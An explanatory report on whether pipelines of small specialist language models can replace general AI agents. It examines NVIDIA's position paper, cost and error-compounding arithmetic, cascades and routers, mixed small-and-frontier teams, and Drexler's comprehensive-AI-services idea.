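# Pipelines of small specialist language models as substitutes for general AI agents

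## What a pipeline of small specialist models is

A pipeline of small specialist models divides a task among several language models, each small enough to run on an ordinary computer and prepared for one narrow kind of work. One model might pull figures from documents, while another writes database queries and a third selects which model runs next. Since 2025, researchers at NVIDIA and elsewhere have proposed that such pipelines take over much of the work that a single large general model now does. How much they can take over depends on what the pipeline contains, especially whether it still includes a large model.

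### Agents and the price of a step

An agent is a language model working in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the record of what has happened so far, then writes an action as a command that ordinary software can execute, such as a web search, a database query or an edit to a file. The software runs the action and adds the result to the record, and the model chooses again until it writes a final answer or reaches a limit. Two early projects established this pattern. ReAct alternated written reasoning with actions, and Toolformer trained a model to decide when to call other programs. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) call the surrounding software the harness. They treat an agent's performance as a property of the model and harness together, since giving the same model a better set of commands can raise its score. The harness matters even more in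 a pipeline because it also controls what information each model receives.

Developers charge for this by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. A model keeps no memory of its own between calls, so at every step it has to take in the whole record again. If the instructions take up *c* tokens and each step adds *d* more, an agent that works for *n* steps reads

*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

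tokens in total, and the second term grows with the square of the number of steps. With 10,000 tokens of instructions, 2,000 more at each step and 50 steps, the agent reads 2.95 million tokens, although the record is only 110,000 tokens long at the end.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models of its time. It costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). At that rate, the reading in the example costs $23.60. Text that the model has processed in the last few minutes and stored in a cache costs only $0.20 per million tokens to read again, plus $10 per million to store. With perfect caching, the same reading costs about $1.65. But a model can't use another model's cache, so a pipeline that passes a long record from model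 to model pays for an uncached reading each time. Giving each model a short extract is cheaper.

Time also adds up, because an agent usually needs the result of one step before it can choose the next. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* that Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting averaged $26.54 and 44.1 minutes per task on an index built from nine difficult tests. The median time for comparable models was 12.9 minutes. Over the whole index, Fable read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million, about a hundred read for each one written. These figures are for the most expensive setting of the most expensive model on the firm's list, and everyday work costs much less.

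A model with a lower price per token can cost more per task. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, but on a coding test that Franzen reports, Opus at maximum effort averaged $12.82 a task, while Fable at high effort averaged $6.72 and scored nearly the same. Any claim that small models save money should therefore be based on the cost per task, including retries and failures.

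### What counts as small, and as a specialist

In this report, a small model is one that fits on a common consumer device and answers quickly enough to serve one user's agent. The definition comes from *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), an NVIDIA paper arguing that small models should do most agent work. In 2025 that meant roughly under 10 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The limit is mostly memory. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, or about 4 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold, if compressed to 4 bits per parameter.

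Other writers set the limit elsewhere. Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, include models of up to 12 billion parameters and occasionally 20 billion, while Artificial Analysis's "small" class runs from 4 to 40 billion. A result for "small models" therefore means little without the parameter count. A cheap model is also not necessarily small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, relays Anthropic's advice to use Haiku 5.5, the lowest tier of its range, for classification, routing and extraction. Advocates of small models have the same kind of work in mind, but Haiku runs only through services that Anthropic controls or licenses, so users can't download it to a laptop.

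A specialist is a model trained or set up for one narrow kind of work. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Sharma and Mehta recommend collecting 10,000 to 50,000 records of successful agent runs, grouping them by type of task, and training a separate add-on for each group. If the examples come from a larger model, the training is a form of distillation. A specialist can also be a general small model with fixed instructions and a short list of tools, but this specialises only the harness, and the model itself is no better at the work than before.

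### One task in five arrangements

Suppose a company wants to check 200 supplier invoices against 30 contracts and send its finance director a report on overcharges. For most invoices, this means finding the invoiced price and the contract price and subtracting one from the other. A few are harder. For example, one contract has an amendment that changes the discount halfway through the year, and the new discount depends on an annual volume that someone has to add up from the other invoices.

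The usual design gives the whole job to one general agent. A frontier model has to open the files, look up the contracts, do the sums, notice the amendment, and write the report. This is the simplest system to build, but it is wasteful because a model that can interpret the amendment spends most of its time copying numbers out of forms.

A router picks one model for each request and does not divide the request. If the company submits the whole job as one request, the router sends all of it to one model, which saves little. Routing becomes useful when the company's own software sends each invoice separately, because most can then go to a small model and the rest to a frontier model. However, the router must estimate how hard each invoice is before any model has worked on it, and the invoice under the amended contract looks much like the others.

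A cascade puts off that judgement until a small model has answered, then passes the request to a stronger model if the answer looks unreliable. In the version that Sharma and Mehta sketch, the first answer must fit a prescribed format and have a low enough estimated uncertainty. If it fails, a second small model attempts a repair, and the frontier model takes over only if the repair fails too. A format check will catch a missing price but not a wrong one. The measure they propose, cost per successful task, has the same weakness. It divides total spending by the number of outputs that fit the format and run without error, so an invoice record with last year's discount would count as a success.

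In a small-only team, every model is small, including the orchestrator, which divides the job, chooses a model or tool for each part and decides when the work is done. The models that carry out the parts are called workers. For the invoices, one worker might extract prices and dates, another might find the relevant clauses, ordinary code would do the subtraction, and a last worker would write the report. The designers can add a second check, allow several attempts or send doubtful cases to a person, but they cannot call on a stronger model, even for the amended contract. If the worker that finds clauses misses the amendment, a supplier may be wrongly accused of overcharging.

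A mixed team can use the same small orchestrator and workers but add at least one frontier model to the pool, the set of models the orchestrator may call. The orchestrator keeps the extraction local and sends the amended contract, and perhaps the final draft of the report, to the frontier model. ToolOrchestra, a small orchestrator that can call frontier models, is an example. Mixed teams can also put the large model in charge. Franzen quotes an engineer at the software company Datadog who likened Fable 5.2 to an incident commander that sends faster models to gather information. Franzen also describes a set-up in which a cheaper model does the work and consults Fable when it gets stuck.

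The small-only team and the mixed team can perform very differently even if they share almost all their parts. In an invented example, a job has 20 steps and succeeds only if every step does. Nineteen are easy, and a small model gets each of them right 99% of the time. The last is hard, and a small model gets it right 30% of the time and a frontier model 90%. If the steps fail independently, the small-only team finishes the job correctly about 25% of the time and the mixed team about 74%. The mixed team's builders could truthfully report that small models handled 95% of the steps, although the one remaining step accounts for the whole difference between the teams. Agent work often has this structure, since a single misread clause can spoil an otherwise correct report.

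Only the small-only team works without a frontier model, so a company that runs one needs no account with a frontier developer and can keep its contracts on its own computers. A mixed team stops working as designed if the developer raises its prices, refuses the customer or withdraws the model. Evidence that mixed teams perform well therefore does not show that people can do without frontier developers.

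The ideas behind these arrangements predate the current enthusiasm for small models. In 2023 HuggingGPT, from Zhejiang University and Microsoft, used ChatGPT as an orchestrator that planned a task, picked specialist models from the public library Hugging Face and combined their outputs. FrugalGPT, from Stanford in the same year, was a cascade of commercial models. Sharma and Mehta cite it as nearly matching the accuracy of the best single model at about 98% lower cost. In 2024 researchers led from Berkeley popularised the name "compound AI systems" for software that combines several model calls, search components and tools. Neither HuggingGPT nor FrugalGPT was a small-only design in the terms used here, because HuggingGPT used one of the strongest models of its day as its orchestrator and FrugalGPT could fall back on one.

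### General-agent competence and how to test it

General-agent competence here means the ability of a whole system, however many models it contains, to complete varied tasks it wasn't built for, from start to finish, about as well as the best single agents of the same date. A team of models that equals a frontier model only on invoices hasn't shown this general ability. The date matters because agents are now far better than the best agent of 2024. No single test measures all of this, and research on pipelines relies on five partial tests.

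Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tests expert knowledge and reasoning. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues collected 2,500 questions with short, checkable answers from nearly 1,000 specialists in over a hundred subjects, and rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer. The best score on the full set was then 8%. About 14% of the questions include an image, so researchers testing text-only models often use a subset, which has 2,158 questions according to *ReThinker* (2026). Scores on the subset and the full set are not strictly comparable. Phan and colleagues also cautioned that a high score would not by itself show that a model can do research independently, because the questions are closed-ended and their answers are already known.

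GAIA is closer to an assistant's daily work. Its 466 questions are easy for people to understand but require browsing the web, reading files and combining the results. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, found that people answered 92% correctly and GPT-4 with plugins 15%. The questions have three levels, which *AIOS* (2024) describes as ranging from at most five steps with little tool use to long sequences with many different tools. Higher spending on GAIA can bring little improvement in score. On its 165 public validation questions, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 64.8% for Claude Opus 4 at a cost of $665.89 and 64.2% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet at $122.49 in the same harness, a difference of one correct answer for an extra $543.

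FRAMES, which researchers at Google and Harvard released in 2024, tests search and synthesis with 824 questions, each of which needs facts from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. τ²-Bench, which the company Sierra released in 2025, tests how an agent behaves over a conversation. The agent plays a customer-service worker for an airline, a shop or a telephone company, and must follow the company's rules while using its tools to help a simulated customer. In the telephone cases the customer can act too, for instance by changing a setting on the phone, so the agent also has to give instructions. Zhu and Cai warn, based on the original τ-bench, that a system that sometimes completes a task can look much worse when it must succeed on every repeated attempt. The same warning applies to τ²-Bench.

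*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the definition above. It contains 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, and the best agent reached 2.5% in October 2025.

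Frontier models have since moved well past that mark. Mowshowitz calls Fable 5.2's result on the Remote Labor Index a large and important gain, enough by itself to show that the model can handle tasks that were impossible before. Fable 5.2 also scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, which includes a version of HLE. That is the highest score of 74 models, and the median for comparable models is 40. Anyone who claims that a pipeline equals a general agent has to compare it with these models, not with the scores of 2025. However, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two in the title, on everyday tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for its employees.

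## NVIDIA's argument that small models should do most agent work

Much of the debate about small models in agents goes back to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a paper that Peter Belcak and seven colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA published in June 2025. They argue that small models are powerful enough for most of the language work inside agents, and that they are better suited to it and cheaper than large models. Their position paper draws on other researchers' results and reports no experiments of its own.

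Belcak and colleagues argue mostly for combining small and large models, although their title suggests a future without large ones. They want small models to be the default and large ones to be used "selectively and sparingly", where a task needs general reasoning or open conversation. They suggest that every model could in principle be a small specialist only in agents where programmers have written the sequence of steps in advance. In these agents, ordinary code calls a model at fixed points to classify a message or fill in a form, whereas in others a language model decides which tool to call next. A small-only system may work well, but people have already done the planning that a general agent would have to do for itself.

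### Powerful enough, better suited and cheaper

Belcak and colleagues argue that small models are powerful enough by citing cases in which a small model matched or beat a much larger one on published tests. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on commonsense reasoning and writing code, and ran about 15 times faster. Hugging Face's SmolLM2 models, which have at most 1.7 billion parameters, matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools.

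Many of these comparisons are with mid-sized models or with the leading models of an earlier year. Matching those models is enough for tasks whose difficulty stays fixed, such as reading the date off an invoice, and each new generation of small models should be able to handle more of these tasks. But general competence as an agent is judged against the best agents of the same date. Belcak and colleagues also complain that developers judge small models by general benchmarks rather than by agent work, yet much of their own evidence comes from general benchmarks.

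Small models are suited to agent work, the argument goes, because an agent uses little of what a general model can do. Instructions and tool lists confine the model to a few kinds of output, so a small model fine-tuned to produce them should do as well. The output also has to fit a format that software can read, and a model trained on a single format is less likely to use another. Because small models cost little to train, a developer can keep one for each kind of call and retrain it when a rule or a form changes. The developer can also use the prompt and answer from each call to train the next specialist.

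Belcak and colleagues estimate that running a model with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning the smaller model takes a few hours on a graphics processor. In a talk written up as Arize's *NVIDIA's Peter Belcak Distills Why Small Language Models are the Future*, Belcak said that the ratio holds when the operator can keep the processor busy, and that it also depends on whether the large model is a mixture of experts. That design uses only some of the model's parameters for each token, so it needs less computation than the model's size suggests.

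NVIDIA has a commercial interest in both large and small models. It earns most of its revenue from data-centre chips, which train and run the large models that the paper argues agents should use less. But it also supplies what a switch to small models would require. NVIDIA's *How Small Language Models Are Key to Scalable Agentic AI*, a blog post promoting the paper, recommends the company's Nemotron models, its NeMo software for training and monitoring agents, and ChatRTX, which runs models on consumer graphics cards. A customer who takes the advice may well keep buying from NVIDIA. Belcak also gave a commercial motive in the talk, saying that many enterprise customers have already captured much of their market and now want the same results at a lower cost. NVIDIA notes on the paper's project page that the views are the authors' own. The claims need testing by people who don't sell the hardware,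 though NVIDIA's interests don't count against the reasoning itself.

### Three objections, two of them conceded

Belcak and colleagues discuss three objections and largely concede two. One is that a small specialist costs more to serve than expected for its size. A provider with millions of customers can keep a general model's hardware in use all day, whereas a company with its own specialist may leave its hardware idle and still has to pay engineers to maintain it. Belcak and colleagues accept this view as valid and say "the jury is still out", although they expect falling set-up costs to favour small models. This concession is hard to reconcile with their claim that small models are "necessarily more economical". Another objection is that large models have a head start that the industry may never reverse. They call this a distinct possibility, and count the $57 billion already invested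 in cloud infrastructure among the barriers to change.

Belcak and colleagues do dispute the objection that a large model will always handle language better than a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task. People who hold this view cite scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly as they grow, and research on a "semantic hub", a mechanism that may let large models connect meanings across languages and kinds of data. Belcak's team answers that studies of scaling laws hold the model's architecture constant, while designers can choose one that suits a small model. This is a reason to expect a narrower gap between large and small models than the laws predict, but not to expect the gap to close.

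They also reply that developers can fine-tune a small model until it is reliable enough for the task. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It describes models of 8 and 14 billion parameters trained on invented tasks in simulated environments. The larger one matched Qwen3-235B, which is about 17 times its size, in many parts of two tests of tool use, one of them τ²-Bench. However, 14 billion parameters is above the usual limit for a small model, and the models were trained in tool use broadly, not fine-tuned for narrow tasks as Belcak and colleagues propose. The choice of training examples also mattered a great deal. Reinforcement learning on another recent collection, ToolStar, brought no significant improvement in agent work.

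How much fine-tuning can achieve also depends on how capable the small model is to begin with. *APTBench* (2025) tests base models, which have had general training but not the later training that turns them into assistants. It reports that the smallest models fail to acquire the abilities that agents need, and that about 30 billion parameters may be a good size. But models of similar size also differed widely, apparently because some developers had chosen their training data with agents in mind.

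They also reply that a small model can use more computation on each answer, by reasoning for longer or making several attempts and comparing them. But the extra tokens reduce the savings, and large models can reason for longer too.

### Are the subtasks simple enough?

In their boldest reply, which concerns the semantic hub, Belcak and colleagues argue that agents break complex problems down before calling a model, leaving subtasks "so simple that any general abstract understanding" would be of little use. If that is right, a large model's better understanding of the world hardly matters.

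But a person or a model has to break the problem down, and doing that well requires understanding the whole problem. In the invoice example, they have to notice that one contract has an amendment before they can send it to the right specialist. Belcak said in his talk that a strong general model should decide and plan. The company's blog post likewise reserves large models for complex problems "where subtasks can't be easily decomposed". So under this reply, the orchestrator still needs general understanding, even though the workers don't. The reply works best where programmers have divided the problem in advance.

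Some developers would rather not divide the work. In a letter that NVIDIA posted in July 2025, a reader named Alexei Novikov pointed out that people increasingly present large reasoning models as an alternative to agent workflows. Belcak answered that small models can also reason within specialised tasks. This answer does not explain how a system should handle a task that nobody has divided into specialised parts.

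A short task can also be hard. A worker needs only one word to answer whether a clause about annual volume changes the price on an invoice, but answering correctly requires understanding how the contract fits together. If a subtask needs no general understanding, ordinary software may be able to do it without a language model.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), two researchers at PayPal, tested that last possibility in *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap*. They chose four small decisions that agents make constantly: whether to approve a command without asking a person, which past messages are relevant, whether to save something to memory, and which tool to use. For each, they set a pass mark based on a method that needs little computation and no language model, such as BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with a query. They then gave the tasks to four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8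 billion parameters. A model passed only if it beat the mark by more than the statistical uncertainty.

None of the 16 combinations of model and task passed. To pass the command test, a model had to approve at least 92.1% of the safe commands and at most 16.7% of the risky ones. The smallest model sent nearly every command to a person, the next smallest approved nearly every command, and the largest approved 46% of the risky ones. At finding relevant messages, the best small model placed 35% of them in its top five, compared with 44% for BM25. Llama models also failed all 12 of their tests, and no model passed after the instructions were reworded.

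These failures are limited evidence against Belcak and colleagues, who recommend fine-tuning, because Hu and Ramachandran tested the models without fine-tuning them. They found that the 8-billion-parameter model's internal probabilities separated safe from risky commands quite well. Moving the cut-off for approval reduced its wrong approvals from 46% to 20%, which is still too many to pass but close enough to suggest that training could help. They did not run a frontier model on the same tasks, so the results don't show whether one would have passed.

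The experiment shows that a small model is not automatically the right replacement for a large one. With only one or a few tools to choose from, simple word matching picked the right one almost every time. Its accuracy fell to 59% among several similar tools, which left room for a model to improve on it. For finding messages, the best method used both. Word matching with BM25 cut 419 past messages down to 20, and a 4-billion-parameter model then ranked them, scoring 4.7 percentage points higher than BM25 alone. The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than BM25 at the same job, partly because it wrote longer answers with malformed message identifiers.

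*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a working product, Wactorz, an open-source system that controls household devices. Wactorz calls a language model for five kinds of work: identifying the type of request the user has made, classifying requests about devices, turning those requests into commands, planning automations, and writing the code that runs the automations. The researchers tested nine models on 280 cases, mostly with the product's existing prompts.

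The best all-round local model, Google's Gemma4 26B, showed no statistically significant difference from Anthropic's hosted Claude Sonnet 5 on four of the five tasks. The exception was writing code, where Gemma4 26B succeeded in 40 of 50 cases and Sonnet 5 in all 50. The difference in turning requests into commands fell just short of significance. Gemma4 26B got 110 of 116 right and Sonnet 5 got 115, and Sonnet 5 was right in all five cases where they differed, so a larger test might well show a real difference.

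Whether this counts as a success for small models depends on the definition of "small". Gemma4 26B has 26 billion parameters, well above the usual limit of 10 billion. But it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 4 billion of them for each token, and at 4 bits per parameter it takes up about 13 gigabytes, which a good consumer machine can hold. The strongest model below the limit, Gemma4 E4B, was right in 79% of all cases, compared with 95% for Sonnet 5, and in only half of the planning cases.

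The commands also showed a weakness in the argument about formats. In some cases the user asked for a device that the building did not have, and the right response was to do nothing. One small model, Gemma4 E2B, issued a command in 87% of these cases. Another never acted on a wrong device, but only because it returned an empty list for all 116 requests, including the possible ones. Across the models, 53 of the 70 commands issued for missing devices named a different device that did exist. A check for valid device names would have let all 53 through, because stopping them requires judging whether to act.

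### Converting an agent in six steps

Belcak and colleagues also set out a procedure for moving an existing agent from a large model to small ones.

1. The developer logs every call that the agent makes to a model, apart from conversation with the user. The log holds the prompts, the answers and the contents of tool calls, with encryption and controls on who can read it.
2. After collecting enough data, the developer removes personal and other sensitive information. Belcak and colleagues give 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb for fine-tuning a small model.
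3. Clustering software groups similar calls, which shows the developer recurring tasks such as extracting data or summarising one kind of document.
4. For each task the developer picks one or more candidate models, looking at their abilities, benchmark results, licences and memory needs.
5. The developer fine-tunes each candidate on the examples for its task. A cheap way to do this is LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged.
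6. The developer repeats the process as new data arrives, retraining the specialists and the router that sends calls to them.

The fifth step can include deliberate distillation from the large model, but even without it, the specialist learns from that model's logged answers, including its mistakes. Belcak and colleagues suggest keeping examples from runs that succeeded overall, but a successful run can contain a bad step that happened to do no harm. The procedure also requires a working agent built on a large model. It makes that agent cheaper to run, but doesn't help a developer who never had access to a large model.

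Large operations can collect enough examples for a specialist model sooner than small ones. A company that checks 200 invoices a month, with one extraction call for each, would need 50 months to collect 10,000 examples of extraction. A payments firm might collect them in an hour. Rare tasks, such as interpreting an amended contract, would be the last to get a specialist model.

The six-step procedure also lacks a test of whether the specialist does the job as well as the large model before replacing it, or whether the whole agent still works afterwards. Kasnesis and colleagues added such tests in a study they describe as carrying out the procedure on a deployed system. But they used models as downloaded, without fine-tuning, and did no clustering because they already knew the five kinds of call from the product's design. They therefore tested whether some calls can move to a smaller model,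 but not the steps meant to produce specialists.

### How many calls could small models take over?

In an appendix, Belcak and colleagues estimate how much of this work small models could do in three open-source agents. MetaGPT imitates a software company, with models playing roles such as product manager and engineer. Open Operator automates workflows, and Cradle operates computer programs by reading screenshots and simulating a user's actions.

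| Agent | Calls that small specialists could handle | Work better left to a large model |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 60% | System design, adaptive planning, debugging |
| Open Operator | 40% | Reasoning over several steps, keeping track of a conversation |
| Cradle | 70% | Adapting to a changing screen, resolving unexpected errors |

These percentages are the researchers' judgements. For each agent, they listed the ways it uses a language model, said which ones looked routine and gave a figure. They did not count calls in a log, try a small model on any of them or measure how often the changed agent finished its task, so the difference between 40% and 70% may mean little.

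Even if the figures are right, they count calls, and calls differ in cost and difficulty. In the household system, 81% of the spending on a hosted model went on turning requests into commands, because each of those prompts included a list of every device in the building. A mid-sized local model handled that work well, so moving it saved more than its share of calls would suggest. The calls in the right-hand column of the table may account for more than their share of the difficulty. They determine what the agent does next and what happens after something goes wrong, so, like the one hard step in the 20-step job, they may determine whether the whole task succeeds.

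The estimates thus describe three systems that combine small and large models. Sharma and Mehta propose a similar division of labour in their survey, with small models as the default and large ones kept for complicated reasoning, safety-critical judgement and the synthesis of very long documents.

### Does general work divide into narrow parts?

The older idea behind all of this is that general ability can come from combining many narrow abilities. The engineer Eric Drexler made the best-known case for it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to be a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task, and argued against the common picture of a single agent with a mind of its own. Some services would develop new ones, and together they could in time cover every task that people want done. Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services and held that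 it would itself amount to general intelligence.

Drexler's main evidence was the way people organise difficult work. No one can run a chemical company alone, so it employs chemists, engineers and accountants, who learn their trades separately because each trade depends little on the others. The people who coordinate them need only a limited part of what each specialist knows. Drexler thought the same reasons would hold for machines. He argued that a single system trained to do everything would have to reproduce this division of labour internally, where nobody could inspect it.

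He also described how such a collection might match tasks to services. Software can represent both as points in a space with many dimensions, with similar things close together. When a new task arrives, the system looks for the nearest service. A broad service covers a large region and a narrow one covers a small region. If the task falls outside every region, a slower service that uses more resources builds a new specialist for it. The router in a modern pipeline also matches tasks to models, but most pipelines don't build a new specialist when no existing model fits.

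Economist Robin Hanson observed in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, on Overcoming Bias, that the argument depends on how lumpy tasks are. Drexler's picture works only if tasks divide into pieces narrow enough for separate services. Some work divides this way much more easily than other work. An accountant can close the books without knowing chemistry, but someone editing a novel for consistency has to keep the whole book in mind.

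Even if specialisation is valuable, the specialists need not be separate models. Drexler's own example was a translation system in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small expert networks. The experts specialised during training without anyone specifying how. This system was a mixture of experts, all inside one model. Developers can get some of the benefits of specialisation by building a large model this way, with parts that learn together and don't need to pass messages in words. A pipeline, however, lets its owner inspect the messages and replace one part at a time.

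Drexler's critics have often answered that agents will outcompete narrower systems. The fullest version of that argument is Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which was written in response to Holden Karnofsky, not Drexler. Karnofsky had proposed building AI as a tool like Google Maps, which recommends a route and leaves the driving to a person. Gwern replied that such tools would lose to agents economically, because people want to be taken to their destination, not just given directions, and because keeping a person in the loop slows everything down. If human approval takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process.

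Gwern's second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to examine, how long to work on a problem and when to consult an outside source, and it can learn from the results. It can also choose not to act, so with enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help, it should do at least as well as a tool in every case and better in some.

Neither argument shows that one large model will beat several small ones. A pipeline that edits files and sends messages is already an agent in Gwern's sense, whatever the size of its models. The argument counts against pipelines that follow a fixed sequence of steps written in advance by programmers, because they can't decide to reread the contract or spend longer on a strange invoice. This is a problem for Belcak and colleagues, whose case for small-only systems is strongest for these pipelines.

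Changes in how developers train models have also weakened Drexler's argument, as Matthew Barnett explained in a 2023 post, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*. Drexler's report gave him the impression that developers would train a new model for each task. Since then, they have learned to train one general model at great expense and adapt it cheaply. Barnett imagined an economy in which automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but each further task costs only $1 billion.

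Barnett still expected specialists, since a general model costs more to run than a smaller one adapted to a single task. Translation might need only a small model, while running a company might need one as general as possible. Belcak and colleagues took a similar position two years later. But in Barnett's account the specialists are derived from a few general models, so the market would depend on the few firms able to build the best ones. Specialists that learn from a frontier model's answers, as in the six-step procedure, also depend on those firms.

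In a comment on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, one reader argued that AI could have developed into Drexler's world of combinable services but had instead produced three big laboratories with three big models. Barnett replied that human assistants are also very general, yet human work still divides into specialised jobs. Developments since then give both views some support. A few general models lead the field, but companies now use those models to assign work to cheaper ones, as Franzen describes.

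### How errors compound

Even when a task divides neatly into steps, small differences in the reliability of each step can make a large difference to how often the whole task succeeds. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of what happened before, and that the task fails if any step does. The chance of finishing correctly is then *p*ⁿ. For a task with 50 steps, that is about 8% if each step is 95% reliable and 61% if each is 99% reliable. To finish nine such tasks in ten, the agent would need to be about 99.8% reliable at every step.

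Small differences in reliability compound over long tasks. A model that is right 95% of the time at each step will usually complete a two-step task, but it will nearly always fail a 50-step one, whereas a model that is right 99% of the time will succeed more often than not. The same arithmetic applies to frontier models. But if a developer replaces a large model with a slightly less reliable small one because each call is still good enough, the agent's success rate may fall far more than the reliability of each call does.

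If a perfect check follows each step and the model gets one more attempt after an error, a step fails only when both attempts do. With a 5% error rate per attempt, the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and success over 50 steps rises from 8% to 88%. This situation favors cheap models most, because a second attempt costs little and the check may be a simple test in code.

Few checks are perfect, and if the check catches only half of the errors, each step succeeds about 97.4% of the time and the whole task 26% of the time. Small models may also be poor checkers. The 8-billion-parameter model that Hu and Ramachandran tested missed nearly half of the risky commands. An exact test can check some work, such as whether the figures in a table add up, but there is no such test for whether a discount clause applies to a particular invoice, and the checker may need to understand as much as the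 model doing the work.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but a model that misreads an unusual clause will probably misread it again. Suppose half of the errors are like this, so the model fails on 2.5% of steps however often it tries. Even with a perfect check and unlimited retries, it would then finish at most about 28% of 50-step tasks (0.975⁵⁰ ≈ 0.28). A different model, especially a stronger one, might get those steps right, which is a large part of the case for a mixed team.

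Dependence between steps can also make the simple formula underestimate how often an agent finishes a task. If every step is certain to succeed in half of all tasks, and each step succeeds 90% of the time in the other half, the average reliability is still 95% per step. But the agent now finishes about 50% of tasks rather than 8%, because the failures are concentrated in the hard half. In real work, some errors do no harm, and an agent can notice and repair others. A general agent that can see the whole record is more likely to notice that step 30 contradicts step 4 than a specialist given only a short extract. But an early mistake can mislead everything that follows, and a pipeline adds steps whenever one model hands work to another.

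Kasnesis and colleagues provide a small check of the arithmetic against a working system. They tested planning and coding separately. Gemma4 26B succeeded at 88% of planning cases and 80% of coding cases, and Sonnet 5 at 84% and 100%. For an automation that needs both steps, multiplying these rates gives a predicted success rate of 70% for the local model and 84% for Sonnet, a gap of 14 points. They then ran the live system and had a person judge the results. It completed 12 of 20 such automations with local models throughout and 15 with the hosted model throughout, a gap of 15 points. For direct requests to single devices, which don't require this chain of steps, it completed 24 of 26 with local models and 25 with the hosted model.

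The close agreement is partly luck, because the trial had only 20 automations. Some requests also skipped the coding step because the system found a ready-made recipe. Two automations failed because of the household software rather than a model. One of the software's functions always returned an empty record, so even correct code for counting events would have returned zero. Testing individual calls would not have found this fault. When the researchers sent only the planning and coding to the hosted model and kept everything else local, the system again completed 15 of the 20 automations, and the whole trial cost 28% as much as hosting every call.

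## Sending easy work to small models: routers, cascades and delegation

The household system's developers knew in advance which calls were hard. Most developers can't separate them so clearly, because requests of the same kind can differ in difficulty, as the invoices do. A cascade or a router can sort requests by difficulty as they arrive. In delegation, a frontier model leads the task and decides which parts to give to a smaller model. All three methods keep a frontier model in the system but use it less.

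### Trying the small model first

In a cascade, every request goes to the small model and some go on to the frontier model. If a call costs *s* with the small model and *f* with the frontier model, and the cascade escalates a share *e* of the requests, the average cost per request is

*s* + *ef*

If the small model costs 5% as much as the frontier model and the cascade escalates 40% of requests, the average cost is 45% (5% + 40%) of the cost of sending every request to the frontier model. Even a free small model would only bring this down to 40%, so the developer would save more by escalating less often than by finding a cheaper small model.

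The cost of the first attempt matters more when the two models' prices are closer. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) gives an example in which the frontier model costs 2.7 times as much as the small one. With 20% escalation, the cascade costs 1.54 times the small model's price, which is 43% less than using the frontier model for every request. The cascade would stop saving money if it escalated more than about 63% of requests.

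The formula also assumes that an escalated call costs the same as any other call to the frontier model. It may cost more in a long agent run, because the frontier model has to process the whole record of the run without caching.

The matching formula for accuracy is

(1 − *e*)*a* + *eb*

where *a* is the small model's accuracy on the answers that the cascade accepts, and *b* is the frontier model's accuracy on the requests that it escalates. Both usually differ from the models' average scores, because a working cascade keeps the easy requests and passes on the hard ones.

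In the same example, suppose the small model is right on 95% of the accepted answers and the frontier model on 80% of the escalated requests. The cascade is then right 89% of the time. If the frontier model would get 97% of the other requests right, its accuracy on its own would be about 90%, so the cascade saves 55% of the cost and loses about one percentage point. Escalating the same number of requests at random would cost the same, but if the small model's average accuracy is 70%, overall accuracy would drop to about 78%. The 11-point difference comes entirely from the check that decides which answers to accept.

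vLLM, an open-source project whose software runs language models on servers, offers several such checks in its Semantic Router. vLLM's *Micro-Agent* (2026) describes a loop that measures confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote, or from the margin between its first and second choices. The software can also ask the model to verify its own answer, or use a separate verifier. The operator sets the threshold for escalation. None of these checks would reliably catch the amended contract. A small model that finds a clear price in the main contract and overlooks the amendment may be both confident and wrong.

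The same software can send a request to several models at once and have another model judge or combine their answers. Sakana AI's commercial Fugu system similarly offers a team of models under a single name. This method uses extra calls to improve the answer, whereas the confidence loop is meant to save money.

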